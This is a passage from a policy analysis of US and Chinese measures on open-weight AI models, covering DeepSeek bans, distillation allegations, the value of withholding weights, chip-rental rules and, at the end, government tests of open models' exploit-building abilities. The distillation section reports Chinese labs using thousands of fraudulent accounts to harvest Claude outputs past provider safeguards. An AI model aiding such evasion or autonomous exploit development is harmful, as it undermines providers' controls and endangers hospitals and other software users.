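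Most of the text supports the opposite reading. The ministries exempt what is already public and promise quick licences for the rest. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which relays the state broadcaster's account, points out that MOFCOM explained in more detail what it would leave alone than what it would control. The ministry says it consulted the main companies first, and the result suits them because they can keep giving away weights to attract customers and selling those customers API access. DeepSeek was not deterred from publishing, and four days after the announcement it released DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models.

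Leonhard Xu, of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics, takes a similar view and notes that an export control is usually not a ban (China Money Network). That is true of controls in general, and the United States also allows most exports, but it is little guide to what happens in the few cases a government cares about most.

The draft would encourage open releases in ordinary times and make it easy to block one in a dispute. The encouragement is already visible in the two registrations, but officials have not yet had to decide whether to block a release. A general halt seems unlikely because refusals would also hurt Chinese developers. MOFCOM seems more likely to hold back a single model with unusual hacking capabilities, or to delay licences for a few weeks during a trade dispute.

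### After the comment period

Comments closed on 15 November. The ministries had set no deadline for a final catalogue. Until one takes effect, companies need to register exports of the listed technologies but do not need the proposed licences. The final version could still change the technical thresholds, since the ministries specifically asked for opinions on them and on the simplified procedures.

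The announcement came less than three weeks after Washington and Beijing had agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods and to open a dialogue on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said it showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might soon respond with its own restrictions (China Money Network). The Commerce Department's rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect four days after comments closed. American officials and members of Congress had been trying to restrict China's remote use of chips for some time and would have had reason to do so without Announcement No. 48, so the rule was not necessarily retaliation.

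## Restricting foreign models where they are used

The US federal government can restrict what people subject to American law do with Chinese open-weight models, but it can't stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing them, and it can't recall the copies already on American servers. So far, it has mostly restricted its own use of these models.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Legal basis | Status in the United States |
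|---|---|---|---|
| Device and procurement bans | Agencies and their suppliers | A 2018 supply-chain act; state orders | In force against DeepSeek |
| Disclosure rules | Companies that sell AI products | Procurement rules; a new law for private sales | Partial duty for federal contractors |
| Liability for hosting | Model libraries and cloud companies | A new law | No general rule |
| Entity List | Anyone who exports to the listed company | Export Control Reform Act | Zhipu is on the list |
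| Sanctions | Americans who deal with the company | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Threatened in July 2026 |
| General ban | Everyone in the country | The same act, or a new law | Proposed in Congress |

### Bans inside government

In the summer of 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. His department published the order on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception.

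Accounts differ on when the 60 days began. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, while Bot Mutiny gives 24 July. Even if the period began on the later date, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. A software company whose product includes DeepSeek may have learned of the order only after its government customer could no longer request an exception.

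Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act set up a council of officials from several departments, chaired by the White House budget office, which can recommend that agencies exclude a supplier (GovInfo). The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence and the director of national intelligence for the spy agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). A separate law of December 2025 deals with DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems. DeepSeek would probably struggle to overturn the order in court. The federal appeals court in Washington read the 2018 act broadly when it sided with the government over the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*).

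Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's app and website, which collect personal data and send users' prompts to servers in China. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek, so only his warning that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities applies. The order bans the weights as well as the app and website, which makes it simple to follow, but it names no other Chinese developer, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen. John Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would close this gap by banning all models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems. The bill had not passed when Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, promoted it in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

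Texas, New York and Virginia acted much earlier, restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One order bans anyone from using it on the state's wireless networks, including visitors on their own phones. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and leaks. Italy's data-protection authority went further in January 2025 and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order affected the app, but Italian companies could still download the weights.

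None of these restrictions apply to American businesses that don't sell to the government. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private companies and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek.

### Disclosure and hosting

A disclosure rule would require companies to name the base model in a product so that customers could decide whether to use it. Federal contractors already have a similar but limited duty to make reasonable inquiries about whether they supply or use anything covered by an exclusion order. After an earlier order against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, the National Law Review warned that contractors had to guess what counted as "use". No general federal rule gives private customers the same information, so Anysphere could sell its Composer 2 model without mentioning Moonshot.

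Making companies liable for hosting Chinese models would put pressure on Hugging Face and cloud providers. Congress used this method against TikTok in a 2024 law that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Applying the method to models would be harder, since TikTok is one app and Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have to either delete all the derivatives or decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one.

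An article in War on the Rocks argues that every new compliance requirement risks pushing developers towards less regulated services, possibly Chinese-hosted ones that do no screening. Someone who downloads the same file from ModelScope, a Chinese site, is no worse off. But a small company that can't find an American host may pay for DeepSeek's API instead, and would then be sending its data to China, which is what Mullin wanted agencies to avoid.

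### Entity List, sanctions and a general ban

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts exports to Zhipu, which can make its next model more expensive to train. It doesn't restrict imports, so Americans can download GLM-5.3 without a licence.

Sanctions would go much further. The Treasury can freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with the company. If it sanctioned Moonshot, American cloud companies would have to stop sharing revenue with Moonshot, and American customers would have to stop paying for its API. Hugging Face probably could not keep Moonshot's account open, since running an account is a service to the company.

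It is less clear that sanctions would stop an American from using a free copy obtained from someone else. No money changes hands, and the Berman Amendment exempts both imports and exports of "informational materials" from this sanctions law. Alibaba would also be an awkward target because its shares trade in New York and many American firms buy and sell through it. Sanctions would hurt these investors and firms even if they don't use Qwen.

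The Commerce Department could try a general ban instead. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit transactions in technology from countries it considers adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. That ban worked well because Kaspersky had to stop supplying updates. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without them, but a downloaded model doesn't need them. The 2019 order also rests on the sanctions act, so opponents could again invoke the Berman Amendment.

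Congress could avoid that problem with a new statute. The courts would then have to consider whether a ban violated Americans' right to receive information from abroad. The Supreme Court recognised that right in 1965, in a case about communist propaganda sent by post. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed an import ban that would raise this question, but Congress has not passed it.

### The distillation allegations

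In 2026 American officials' main reason for restricting Chinese models was that their developers had trained them on the outputs of closed American models, a practice known as distillation. A 2025 House committee report had already called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek did this unlawfully. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, and Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Alibaba later faced the same accusation.

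The fullest official account came in September, in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They allege, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development.

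The advisory details who copied which model, but some entries are puzzling. It names twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. They include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The agencies may mean the updated versions DeepSeek released later in 2025, but DeepSeek could not have used either American model to train the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose licence allows anyone to train on its outputs.

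In its R1 paper, DeepSeek denied intentionally adding OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of V3's pretraining. This leaves open what it did in post-training, where another model's answers are most useful. After the order to federal agencies, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". That doesn't address whether the copying happened.

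### How much distillation could explain

The agencies speak of "billions of tokens". Suppose that one developer collected 10 billion. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the collected text would amount to

(10 × 10^9) / (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 0.0007

or 0.07 percent of V3's pretraining text. That is far too little to teach a model languages and general knowledge. But it is plenty for teaching a good base model to reason. DeepSeek's own set of training samples for the small R1 models held about 4.3 billion tokens, and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model those samples worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

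So the reported quantities are large enough to account for much of a model's skill at reasoning, programming or using tools, though they may not have done so in a particular case. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges it reported to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of samples in DeepSeek's R1 set. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other companies, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

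Other parts of Chinese progress can't be copied from a chatbot's answers, including DeepSeek's memory-saving attention design, Alibaba's pretraining on 36 trillion tokens and the engineering needed to keep a large cluster running. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan said the Chinese industry concentrates on efficiency, partly because it has limited access to computing power and capital. Yusuf Mahmood, another witness, put the Chinese frontier about seven months behind the American one and argued that people should increasingly see China's successes in the context of theft. Both accounts have some truth. Distillation may well have saved Chinese developers months of post-training, but they did most of the pretraining and design work themselves.

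The House committees' third and stronger finding is that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data. The public evidence supports this for some skills but not for the models as a whole. The committees received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may have better evidence than they could publish.

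Even if every allegation is true, an American company using one of these models has not necessarily done anything wrong. A developer that opened accounts under false names broke its contract with Anthropic, but Airbnb, which downloaded Qwen, was not a party to that contract. Congress could change this. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would punish the foreign companies that extract the models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*.

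Some advocates of restriction rely less on accusations of theft. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widely used Chinese models create dependence and carry security flaws and propaganda into foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This argument would still apply if Chinese developers stopped distilling, and it would justify much broader restrictions, including on developers nobody has accused of copying.

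### The sanctions dispute of summer 2026

On 21 July Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions on their developers. He said the administration supported open models and objected only to theft. As evidence of theft, he cited "watermarks of our US large language models on many Chinese models" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*).

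A watermark in this sense is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to its model's text, such as a slight preference for certain words. A model trained on enough of that text can pick up the pattern. A published test showing this would be strong evidence, because a chosen pattern is unlikely to appear by chance. Researchers would still need to rule out that the Chinese developer had merely collected web pages where other people had posted the American model's answers.

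Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected the same day. He told Axios there was "zero possibility" that China would drive American companies out of the market. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others then argued against broad limits in a joint letter. All three companies had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models of any nationality, Microsoft was negotiating with Moonshot in August over selling Kimi K3, and Meta opposes limits on distillation because it wants to learn from its rivals' models too. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the accusations, sell closed models that compete with the cheap Chinese ones. Everyone with good information about the accusations also had money at stake, which is a reason to publish the evidence.

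One practical advantage of Bessent's threat over a general ban was that the Treasury could sanction a single developer on the evidence against it without restricting the others. But by November, the House committees were still urging the government to make extraction costly.

### What the House committees recommended

The joint report of 20 November ends with recommendations under five headings. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner want the United States to:

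- build an American alternative;
- know what is running;
- share threat information and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on illicit extraction;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

These headings do not include a ban on private use, though Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes the report as a caution to American firms against using Chinese models. A ban would be hard to reconcile with the committees' finding that American developers offer nothing comparable at the price. In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigators also asked whether national policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

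The American alternative comes first in the list but gets only about one of the twelve pages, while threat information and defences get five. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans also pressed Trump to back low-cost American models. Backing them would probably reduce the use of Qwen more than any measure in the table, since companies chose Qwen for its price and quality and would have little reason to hide a switch away from it.

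The committees can't impose any of this themselves. Agencies could act on some recommendations under existing law, for instance by tightening their contracts, but requiring private companies to disclose their base models would probably need a vote in Congress.

### A renamed model inside an American product

The chairmen concede that tracing a model is much harder than finding Huawei radios on cell towers. For example, a small company in Ohio could download a DeepSeek model, fine-tune it on insurance claims, rename it ClaimsPilot and sell it as an online service to insurers and a federal agency.

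The agency's copy falls under Mullin's order, but enforcing the order requires finding out where ClaimsPilot came from. The agency receives only the model's answers, and tests on answers alone are much less reliable than a comparison of weights. The contract could require the company to name its base model and let an inspector examine the weights file. If the company then lied to get paid, it could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee who reported the lie could receive a share. This threat would probably reveal more than routine testing. An outside developer, not a government inspection, exposed the Chinese model inside Cursor.

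Suppose the Ohio company had started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Meta's Llama trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek. The order probably covers this model, because DeepSeek made and published it. It is less clear whether the order would apply if the company had taken Llama from Meta and trained it on R1's answers itself. In that case, an inspector comparing weights could trace the model only to Llama.

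If "developed using DeepSeek implementations" includes such a model, the order could cover many American products whose developers used some DeepSeek outputs. If it doesn't, a supplier can comply cheaply by transferring the Chinese model's capabilities to an American base model. The resulting model would contain no Chinese weights but might keep some of the Chinese model's behavior, including any bias in its answers.

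The insurers' use of ClaimsPilot is legal today. Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the House report that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law. If the Treasury sanctioned DeepSeek, investigators would usually start by looking for payments, and the Ohio company has made none. A general ban would give investigators a clear violation to prosecute, but they would still have to find it. Airbnb and DoorDash would obey such a ban because they have auditors, lawyers and reputations to protect. A small supplier with a renamed model could ignore it and have a fair chance of not being caught.

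The ban would also put little immediate pressure on Beijing. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so if Airbnb stopped using it, Alibaba would lose no income, while Airbnb would have to pay for a replacement. Chinese developers would lose money mainly from customers who pay for their APIs or rent their models from American cloud companies, and the US government could target those sales with narrower sanctions.

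## Would withholding American weights slow China?

Bans on using Chinese models in the United States do not stop Chinese developers from using American ones. When Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, anyone in China could download it for free. Training it had taken about 31 million chip-hours, worth about $62 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes when estimating its own training costs. Some American politicians and investors have concluded that the United States should stop giving such models to a rival.

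### The case for denial

Supporters of withholding weights base only part of their case on money. They also point out that American developers often publish methods along with weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, and that armed forces can build on the models. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army used a version of Llama to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work.

The most serious point is that a company can download a finished model without having the chips to train it. Since 2022 Washington has tried to keep Chinese companies from assembling enough computing power to train the largest models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 later in 2024, so downloading it gave Chinese developers the product of a training run that none of them had matched.

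A published model would also be an ideal teacher for distillation. In July 2026 Dario Amodei argued in a post for Anthropic that distillation needs much less compute than training from scratch and so lets China partly evade the chip controls. Anthropic can at least close fraudulent accounts and limit queries. If it published the weights of its best Claude model, a Chinese laboratory could generate as much training text as it liked on its own servers. Suppose the laboratory wanted 10 billion tokens from a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter:

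2 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 10^21 FLOP

Sixty-four H100 chips running at a tenth of the speed Meta got in training would finish in less than five days.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers are slowed when American models become harder to distill. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source is anonymous, and the safeguards were only one cause. But if better safeguards on American services can delay a leading Chinese laboratory, publishing the weights of an equally strong model would presumably help it.

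Senator Josh Hawley comes closest to accepting the full argument for withholding American weights, since Just Security interprets his proposed export ban as covering open models too. In 2024 Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early OpenAI investor, asked whether anyone would open-source the Manhattan Project and said AI was more serious for national security.

Others accept the premises but not the remedy. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, but he opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power. He said in the Council's 31 July interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), that nobody in Washington was then pushing to ban open-weight models as such. He said officials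 were worried about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open.

### Zuckerberg's open letter

Mark Zuckerberg published the best-known reply, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. His open letter addressed people who wanted to close American models to keep them from China. He predicted this would fail because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not stop a determined thief. He expected the best models to end up with a few large companies and hostile governments, while start-ups and universities went without. He also thought closed development made the United States less likely to lead.

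The prediction about leadership was half right. American companies kept their best models closed, and two years later McGuire still estimated that China was six to eight months behind them. But Chinese developers took the lead among open models.

The point about theft is harder to judge. Since 2024, the main public accusations against Chinese developers have concerned fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, not stolen weights. Stealing a leading model may be harder than Zuckerberg made it sound, or distillation may be easier. A stolen model is also less useful than a published one because, although an intelligence agency could run it in secret, Moonshot could not license it to Microsoft.

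Theft would be a bigger problem if developers stopped publishing weights but still shared them with approved customers. Just Security warned in 2025 that such controls are vulnerable to theft and to intermediaries, as chip controls already are. Weights are more vulnerable than chips because they can be copied. A smuggler has to obtain every chip a buyer needs, while one dishonest customer could supply all of China with a single copy of the weights.

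Zuckerberg soon became more cautious. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that he now cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This concern was about safety and did not change his view about China. His commercial position has also changed. In 2024 he wrote that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, but that is no longer true of its best ones.

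### What the weights are worth to a rival

The $62 million overstates what Chinese developers gained from Llama 3.1 405B. They already had base models of their own. Five months later DeepSeek published V3, which was better and had cost far less to train, so matching Llama did not require a training run as expensive as Meta's.

Withholding weights would not keep the methods secret, since Meta could still publish its paper without the model. The government would also have to stop American researchers from publishing, which is a much larger step. Such a ban would achieve less now than in 2023 because Chinese laboratories publish their own methods.

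The military argument has a similar weakness. ChatBIT's makers could have used Baichuan or Qwen instead of Llama. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. American restrictions on open releases would not stop China from doing this.

Opponents of denial have the most trouble with the argument about chips and distillation. They can reply that a free model still needs hardware to run on. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A free American model of the same size would have left it just as short of computing capacity. But a Chinese company that lacks the chips to serve more customers can still learn just as much from the model, because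 the 64 chips in the example above are a trivial number for any large laboratory.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta keep their best weights closed for their own reasons, and the American models that are published are weaker than China's Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) concludes that trying to withhold open weights from China would deny its laboratories little. That is right about the models available now, but it would no longer hold if an American laboratory published a frontier model.

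### A test for the delay

Just Security's 2025 article says that the risk a release adds depends on whether comparable models already exist. To turn this into a length of time, suppose that the United States blocks a release. A Chinese developer can rebuild the model or wait until somebody else offers one as good, and it will use whichever comes first:

delay = min(R, S)

R is the time needed to rebuild the model, and S is the time until an equal substitute appears, both counted from the day the weights would have been released. If a substitute is already available, S and the delay are both zero.

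In 2023 Llama had few rivals. Meta released Llama 2 70B on 18 July 2023 after training it on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The same training would take 53 days on the 1,024 A800 chips that Baichuan was using at the time. With three more months for collecting data, trial runs and post-training, R is about five months. If Yi-34B counts as the substitute, S is three and a half months, because 01.AI released it in early November. S is shorter than R, so the delay is three and a half months.

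Both assumptions can be questioned. Yi-34B was not equally good at everything, and it borrowed Llama's design, so without Llama it might have arrived one to three months later. The delay could then have reached five months, and rebuilding would have been quicker than waiting that long. But a developer with plenty of hardware could have switched in September to Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates. For work in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen-14B was a good substitute by late September, which makes the delay about two months.

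By late 2026, the effect of withholding American weights depends almost entirely on which model Washington withholds. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October. If K3 is at least as good for a Chinese developer's purpose, blocking Meta's release would not have delayed that developer. A developer that found K3 too large might have lost a few weeks trying smaller Chinese models.

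Suppose an American laboratory wanted to publish a model as good as the best closed ones. By McGuire's estimate, an equal Chinese model would be six to eight months away. Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases, which gives a rough value for R, although its next model might still fall short. The delay would then be about six months. Selling the model as a closed service first would shorten the delay, because rivals would spend that time catching up. Ten weeks of closed sales, which is probably what Meta did with the model behind Muse Spark Open, would reduce it to about four months.

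| Withheld release | R: rebuild | S: equal substitute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023, general use | 5 months | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023, work in Chinese | 5 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | about 6 months | already available | none |
| Frontier model, late 2026, published at launch | about 6 months | 6 to 8 months | about 6 months |
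| Frontier model, late 2026, published after ten weeks | about 4 months | 4 to 6 months | about 4 months |

The last two rows rest on a disputed estimate of how far China lags. McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment that put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The benchmark survey that found open models matching closed ones after two to five months would give a shorter delay. The rows also assume that no other company, such as one in France or Abu Dhabi, publishes an equal model first.

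An order against open releases would therefore have had some effect in 2023, but it would not affect most releases now. It could still delay Chinese developers by several months in a case that has not yet come up.

### Chips as the other lever

Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who rents its chips. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 relies on this. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. The department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as a way to stop them from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It said the rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council.

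Morrison Foerster explains that data centres which pool their resources over a network count together towards the rule's limit of about 760 H100s, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one customer's computing across several sites. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible export restrictions. The rule also added licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

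If Moonshot were cut off from all its rented chips abroad, it would expect to need at least a year for each major release, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. What this would cost Moonshot depends on how much each release improves. Say that a new Moonshot model is L months behind the American frontier on the day it comes out and that Moonshot releases one every g months. While users wait for the next one, the model ages by g/2 months on average, so

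average gap = L + g/2

If L is seven months, doubling g from 6 to 12 months raises the average gap from 10 months to 13. This assumes Moonshot can use the longer interval to make a correspondingly bigger improvement. If each release takes twice as long but brings the same improvement as before, Moonshot falls another six months behind with every release.

The second possibility could make chips a much stronger lever than weights. Withholding a model delays a rival once, by the amount in the table, while a shortage of chips can hold back every later model, including those that don't build on American weights. The shortage would also make withholding weights more effective, since a laboratory with fewer chips needs longer to rebuild whatever it can't download.

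So far the evidence for this is a forecast. Anonymous sources spoke about Moonshot a week after the rule took effect and described a complete loss of access, but the rule still permits licences and smaller rentals. Tencent said in November that its next model would be delayed, and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028. An analyst at Counterpoint Research linked the slowdown to the chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). But earlier controls and supply problems may have contributed as much as the new rule.

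Chinese companies can also adapt. While Zhipu's GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was running late, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion. Zhipu says a new design lets the smaller model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. American chip controls can also be evaded. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

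Over a longer period, restrictions may help China's own suppliers. Stout cites a study of a 2007 American export rule by Ernest Liu and three other economists. They found that imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Stout thinks the chip controls are expensive and slow China without stopping it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They also note that after Washington approved some exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying them, to create demand for Chinese chips.

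The narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how far Chinese laboratories would have got with all the chips they wanted. McGuire thinks China has become more reliant on American technology as its models have grown. Even Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, a 2026 article against restricting American open models, accepts that export controls may gain time and make it harder for a rival to reach the frontier.

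### Lost users

That article mainly objects that restricting American open weights would probably not slow China and would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. Governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford to train their own models would build on whatever they could download. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter published in July, likewise warns against "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. Microsoft counts more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories, including OpenAI and Google. Neither the article nor the letter estimates how many users would leave.

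Meta's history is the closest thing to a measurement of what withholding American weights would do. Llama lost most of its share of new derivatives in the eighteen months to February 2026, and Meta released no new general-purpose model in the last ten of those months. Most of the developers who left Llama seem to have gone to Qwen. But Qwen's share had already reached 40 percent by May 2025, a month after Llama 4 came out, so much of the switch happened before Meta's pause could have caused it. The figures show that users will move to a better Chinese model, but not how many would move because of a restriction alone.

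Graylin and Rosenwasser offer more recent evidence from June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off two of its models. The next day Zhipu released GLM-5.2, promoting it as a model users anywhere could download and run themselves. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order.

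Zhipu's advertising may well have been a response to the order, but the company must have been preparing the release for months, because nobody trains a large model overnight. The two writers also say that the order did hard-to-repair damage to foreign users' trust, but they give no survey or customer figures. Companies did switch to Chinese models around that time. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) mentions the start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic to DeepSeek, but its reason was cost.

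The June order also differs from a blocked release because it took away a service that people were already using. A company running Llama or Nemotron would keep its model if Washington blocked the next one. Foreign governments might still conclude from either action that they should not base their plans on American models.

American developers have fewer users to lose than they did in 2024, since Chinese models already lead in downloads and derivatives. By restricting weights, the United States would mainly give up the chance to win users back, when several new American models have found users quickly.

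### Research, investment and standards

American researchers use open weights to study how models work and to build defensive tools, and Stout expects restrictions to burden both. This is plausible, but no one has measured it. Researchers could do much of the work on Chinese models instead, so restrictions would hurt research less than they would hurt the American developers who now benefit from outside improvements to their models. Just Security's 2025 article also doubts that open models advance the frontier much. It says they speed up adaptation, but that closed models and large amounts of compute have produced most of the leading advances.

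A badly designed restriction could do more direct harm. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. If a rule required a licence for every foreigner with access to unpublished weights, as the June order briefly did for Anthropic's weights, laboratories would have to lock out many of the engineers who build their models. Officials could avoid this by restricting only the publication of weights.

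Some people see open weights as a threat to American research because free models reduce the income that pays for the next closed one. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, though Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes him as personally supportive of them. Stout answers that customers will keep paying for frontier models if these are worth the premium, and that if they stop paying, competition is working as it should. He adds that a ban would protect a small group of American firms from that competition.

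Neither has measured the effect on investment. However, Ball was responding to Kimi K3, which would still be available for free after an order against American releases. OpenAI would still face its Chinese competitors, though fewer American ones.

The claim about standards is the least tested. The 2026 Just Security article predicts that the country whose models become the building blocks of AI will earn the commercial returns and gain lasting influence over security, standards and trust. Its 2025 predecessor was more cautious, calling open-source AI one of several instruments of national influence, alongside trade, investment and alliances. Llama is the best available precedent. The software that programmers wrote for its design now also runs Qwen and DeepSeek, and it did not keep developers loyal to Meta.

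## Whether dangerous capabilities justify restricting release

A government might want to keep a model's weights off the internet even if no rival country gained from them. Criminals in any country, including the developer's own, could use a capable model to break into hospital networks. On this argument, even a short delay can be worthwhile because it gives software companies and their customers time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. The best evidence from 2026 is about hacking, and much of it is about a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

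### What the tests found

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw, for example to run commands on somebody else's computer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of the Chinese model.

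Open-weight models followed closed ones in cyber capability within months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for NIST, the US standards institute. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June, about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Two weeks later CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets toward a working exploit. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32 percent and beat GLM-5.2. On 17 September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

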